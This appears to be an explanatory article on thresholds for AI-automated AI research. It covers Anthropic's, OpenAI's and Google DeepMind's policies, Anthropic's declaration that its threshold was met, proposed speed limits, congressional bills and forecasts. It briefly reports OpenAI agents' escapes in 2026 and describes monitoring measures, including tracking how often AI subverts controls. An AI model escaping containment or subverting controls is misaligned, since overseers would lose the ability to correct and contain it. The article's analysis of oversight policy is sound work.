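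1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
2. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has sustained over at least three model generations, in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
3. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not to more staff or computing power, for example.
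4. The trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues.

The second condition compares progress with the earlier rate, so it is harder to meet if ideas have become harder to find. Suppose Anthropic's models once gained 15 points a year without much help from AI, but would now gain only ten without it. If AI raises the gain to 20, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but only a third faster than before. Anthropic would meet its threshold only when the gain reached 30.

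Anthropic changed the wording in July to settle cases like this one. It said that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that this has been hard to put into practice. If AI only offsets the growing difficulty of research, the rate of progress might stay steady instead of accelerating.

An earlier change, in April 2026, mattered more. The February version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress itself. In March its research staff had reported a median fourfold increase in productivity, so Anthropic might already have met the threshold if it had referred to productivity.

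### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation.

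OpenAI requires stronger security at its High threshold. It promises to halt further development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that promise is much firmer than the one Anthropic now makes.

Google DeepMind also has two levels in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than before, and the second when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both levels call for better protection against model theft, with a higher standard for the second. Google DeepMind also reviews the case for a model's safety before releasing it or using it internally on a large scale.

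OpenAI's High level is probably the easiest of these to reach. If every researcher had one such assistant, research labour would roughly double. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 1.5 times as fast, assuming no extra compute for experiments. OpenAI's Critical level is far more demanding than Anthropic's doubling, even more so than you would expect from comparing five with two.

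The example in Anthropic's policy shows why. In it, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one, or three times the previous pace. The table extends the calculation to OpenAI's fivefold pace and to a threefold pace, which METR asked forecasters about in 2025. The last column assumes, as Cotra does, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that compute for experiments grows no faster than before.

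| Overall pace | Yearly growth in effective compute | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 81-fold | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 729-fold | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5 times | 59,049-fold | 9 times | 81 times |

If compute for experiments rose in step with labour, the uplifts would be only 3, 5 and 9. Even so, a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's Critical level.

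### What Anthropic plans to do at its threshold

Anthropic's old policy committed it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors advanced quickly, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

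The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do instead once it meets the threshold for automated research:

- Complete ambitious security projects meant to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, whether by employees or by AI systems.
- Assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings.
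- Get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.
- Publish its progress on all of these, with at least one independent reviewer.

Anthropic had already begun some of this work. It launched the security projects by April 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* it met its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal covered only its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes its roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments, though it accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

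Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy contains two promises to delay development if necessary, but both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past the threshold. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI seems too close behind for the first promise to apply, and its agents' escapes in 2026 make the second unlikely to apply soon.

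Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They would require a developer to show that neither a state-backed team nor its own chief executive could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard on its own.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

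The declaration came in one of Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

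According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed in the November filing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later models without substantial human oversight. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

METR published its estimate of a doubled pace on 5 November. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that the threshold had been met. It said it had based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on its observations of current models.

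The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading. It also makes sense to count expected progress, because capability scores describe models that already exist. A company that waited for the scores could make its safety decisions after the work those decisions were supposed to govern.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. There is also disagreement about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR thought it might have, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

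If Anthropic applied its definition in full, its declaration is a stronger claim than METR's. METR estimated how fast progress has been, while Anthropic's fourth condition requires the trend to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic expects to have more chips and people, so it still isn't claiming that progress would keep speeding up if both stayed fixed.

It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The policy's promises to delay and its requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold. The day before the declaration, Anthropic said its newest released model hadn't crossed the threshold. The company told investors it was still evaluating the implications, and on 2 December it still listed the July version of the policy as the latest.

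### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, control over the pace of the most advanced AI, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

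Burtsev's model gives a rough estimate of how much such waits could slow progress. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month development cycle, an improvement can grow at most about fivefold a year. Adding 14 days to each cycle lowers the limit to about fourfold, and adding 60 to 90 days lowers it to between 2.3 and 2.7 times a year. The real effect of the waits would be smaller, because a company could continue its research with older models in the meantime.

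Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to the whole approach. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

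### Proposals in the US Congress

Amodei's principles are not a bill, and none of the bills that would restrict self-improving AI has become law. The SAFE AI Act, which comes closest to a speed limit, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

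Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. According to a November article in Reason, Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

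Lawmakers who want to ban recursive self-improvement would have to define it. A broad definition could cover an agent that adjusts a learning rate, while a ban on only full automation might not apply until most of the acceleration had already happened. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it restricts what a company does with a new model, regardless of what the model can do. But someone would still have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and alignment experiments take almost the same skills as capabilities research.

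Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What GovAI would measure

A law or a company policy is only as good as the data behind it. Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI don't propose a single threshold. They recommend tracking many measures together, because each is unreliable alone:

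- **How much AI does:** the number of human researchers, how companies divide their computing power between uses, and capital's share of research spending.
- **How it affects progress:** test results and staff surveys that compare safety research with capabilities research.
- **How it affects oversight:** how researchers spend their time, how much AI influences high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, how often AI subverts controls, and which errors human reviewers missed.

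The measures work best in combination because one alone, such as capital's share of spending, can be ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on computing power, so capital's share is two thirds. Spending another $3 billion on running agents would raise the share to five sixths, but so would spending it on larger experiments. The share therefore means little without a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power.

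The breakdown would also help show whether progress can sustain itself. In this example, agents take up half of the research budget, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate is roughly the minimum share needed for self-sustaining progress.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Alan Chan's group suggests that companies report them to governments in confidence and that governments publish only industry totals. Outside researchers could estimate others, such as headcount, from public sources. Rechecking past work for errors that reviewers missed would be the most expensive measure for companies, but it would also give the most direct evidence about the oversight gap.

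### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

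Seventeen experts described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Experts were also split on whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response, though almost all favoured more transparency.

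These counts can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined or didn't reply. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented.

Twenty interview participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce, and one participant thought $100,000 of it might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Ten participants mentioned companies'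 need for revenue and investment as a reason to release. So far the companies have kept releasing strong models, though staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to stop.

### Forecasts with numbers

Other forecasters have given probabilities, but for different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's 2025 pilot study | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
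| Superforecasters in the same study | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | 8% (median) |
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | Fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |

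(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.)

Clark's 60% and the experts' 20% are compatible if only full automation could triple the pace, and would do so one time in three. Clark also has a financial interest in Anthropic, though many investors and regulators would find his forecast alarming.

METR's participants made their forecasts before there was any sign of a doubled pace at Anthropic, and they would probably give higher numbers today. But a doubling is less than two thirds of the way to a tripling. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before for a doubling and five times as fast for a tripling, and the uplift needed could rise from 9 to 25.

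The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

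### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

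This is a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8%, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will replace researchers, because neither revenue nor benchmark scores measure research judgement. Experts have also overestimated AI, for instance by predicting that it would greatly speed up programmers in METR's 2025 trial, where it slowed them down.

### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would limit automated research. Forecasters who think agents can get around the shortage expect a large acceleration soon after full automation, while those who think labour is a poor substitute for compute expect a much smaller one. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict and don't settle the question.

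Forecasters also differ in how much they infer from evidence about Anthropic. The AI Futures Project updated its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up the company's research. If most of that acceleration came from reinforcement learning or extra compute, as nostalgebraist and Tadepalli suggest it might have, the case for 2027 is weaker. Most of the evidence that could settle this is not public, so forecasters have to judge how far to trust METR's reading of it.

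The group's forecast about virtually all tasks also requires AI to progress from narrow capabilities to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect that progress to be slow, but by the AI Futures Project's numbers, the two milestones could be less than a year apart.

Some forecasts depend on what people decide to do. The AI Futures Project's forecast date for AI replacing the best researchers assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay would barely affect a forecast that covers the whole of 2027, but the pause Lifland wants would make it wrong.
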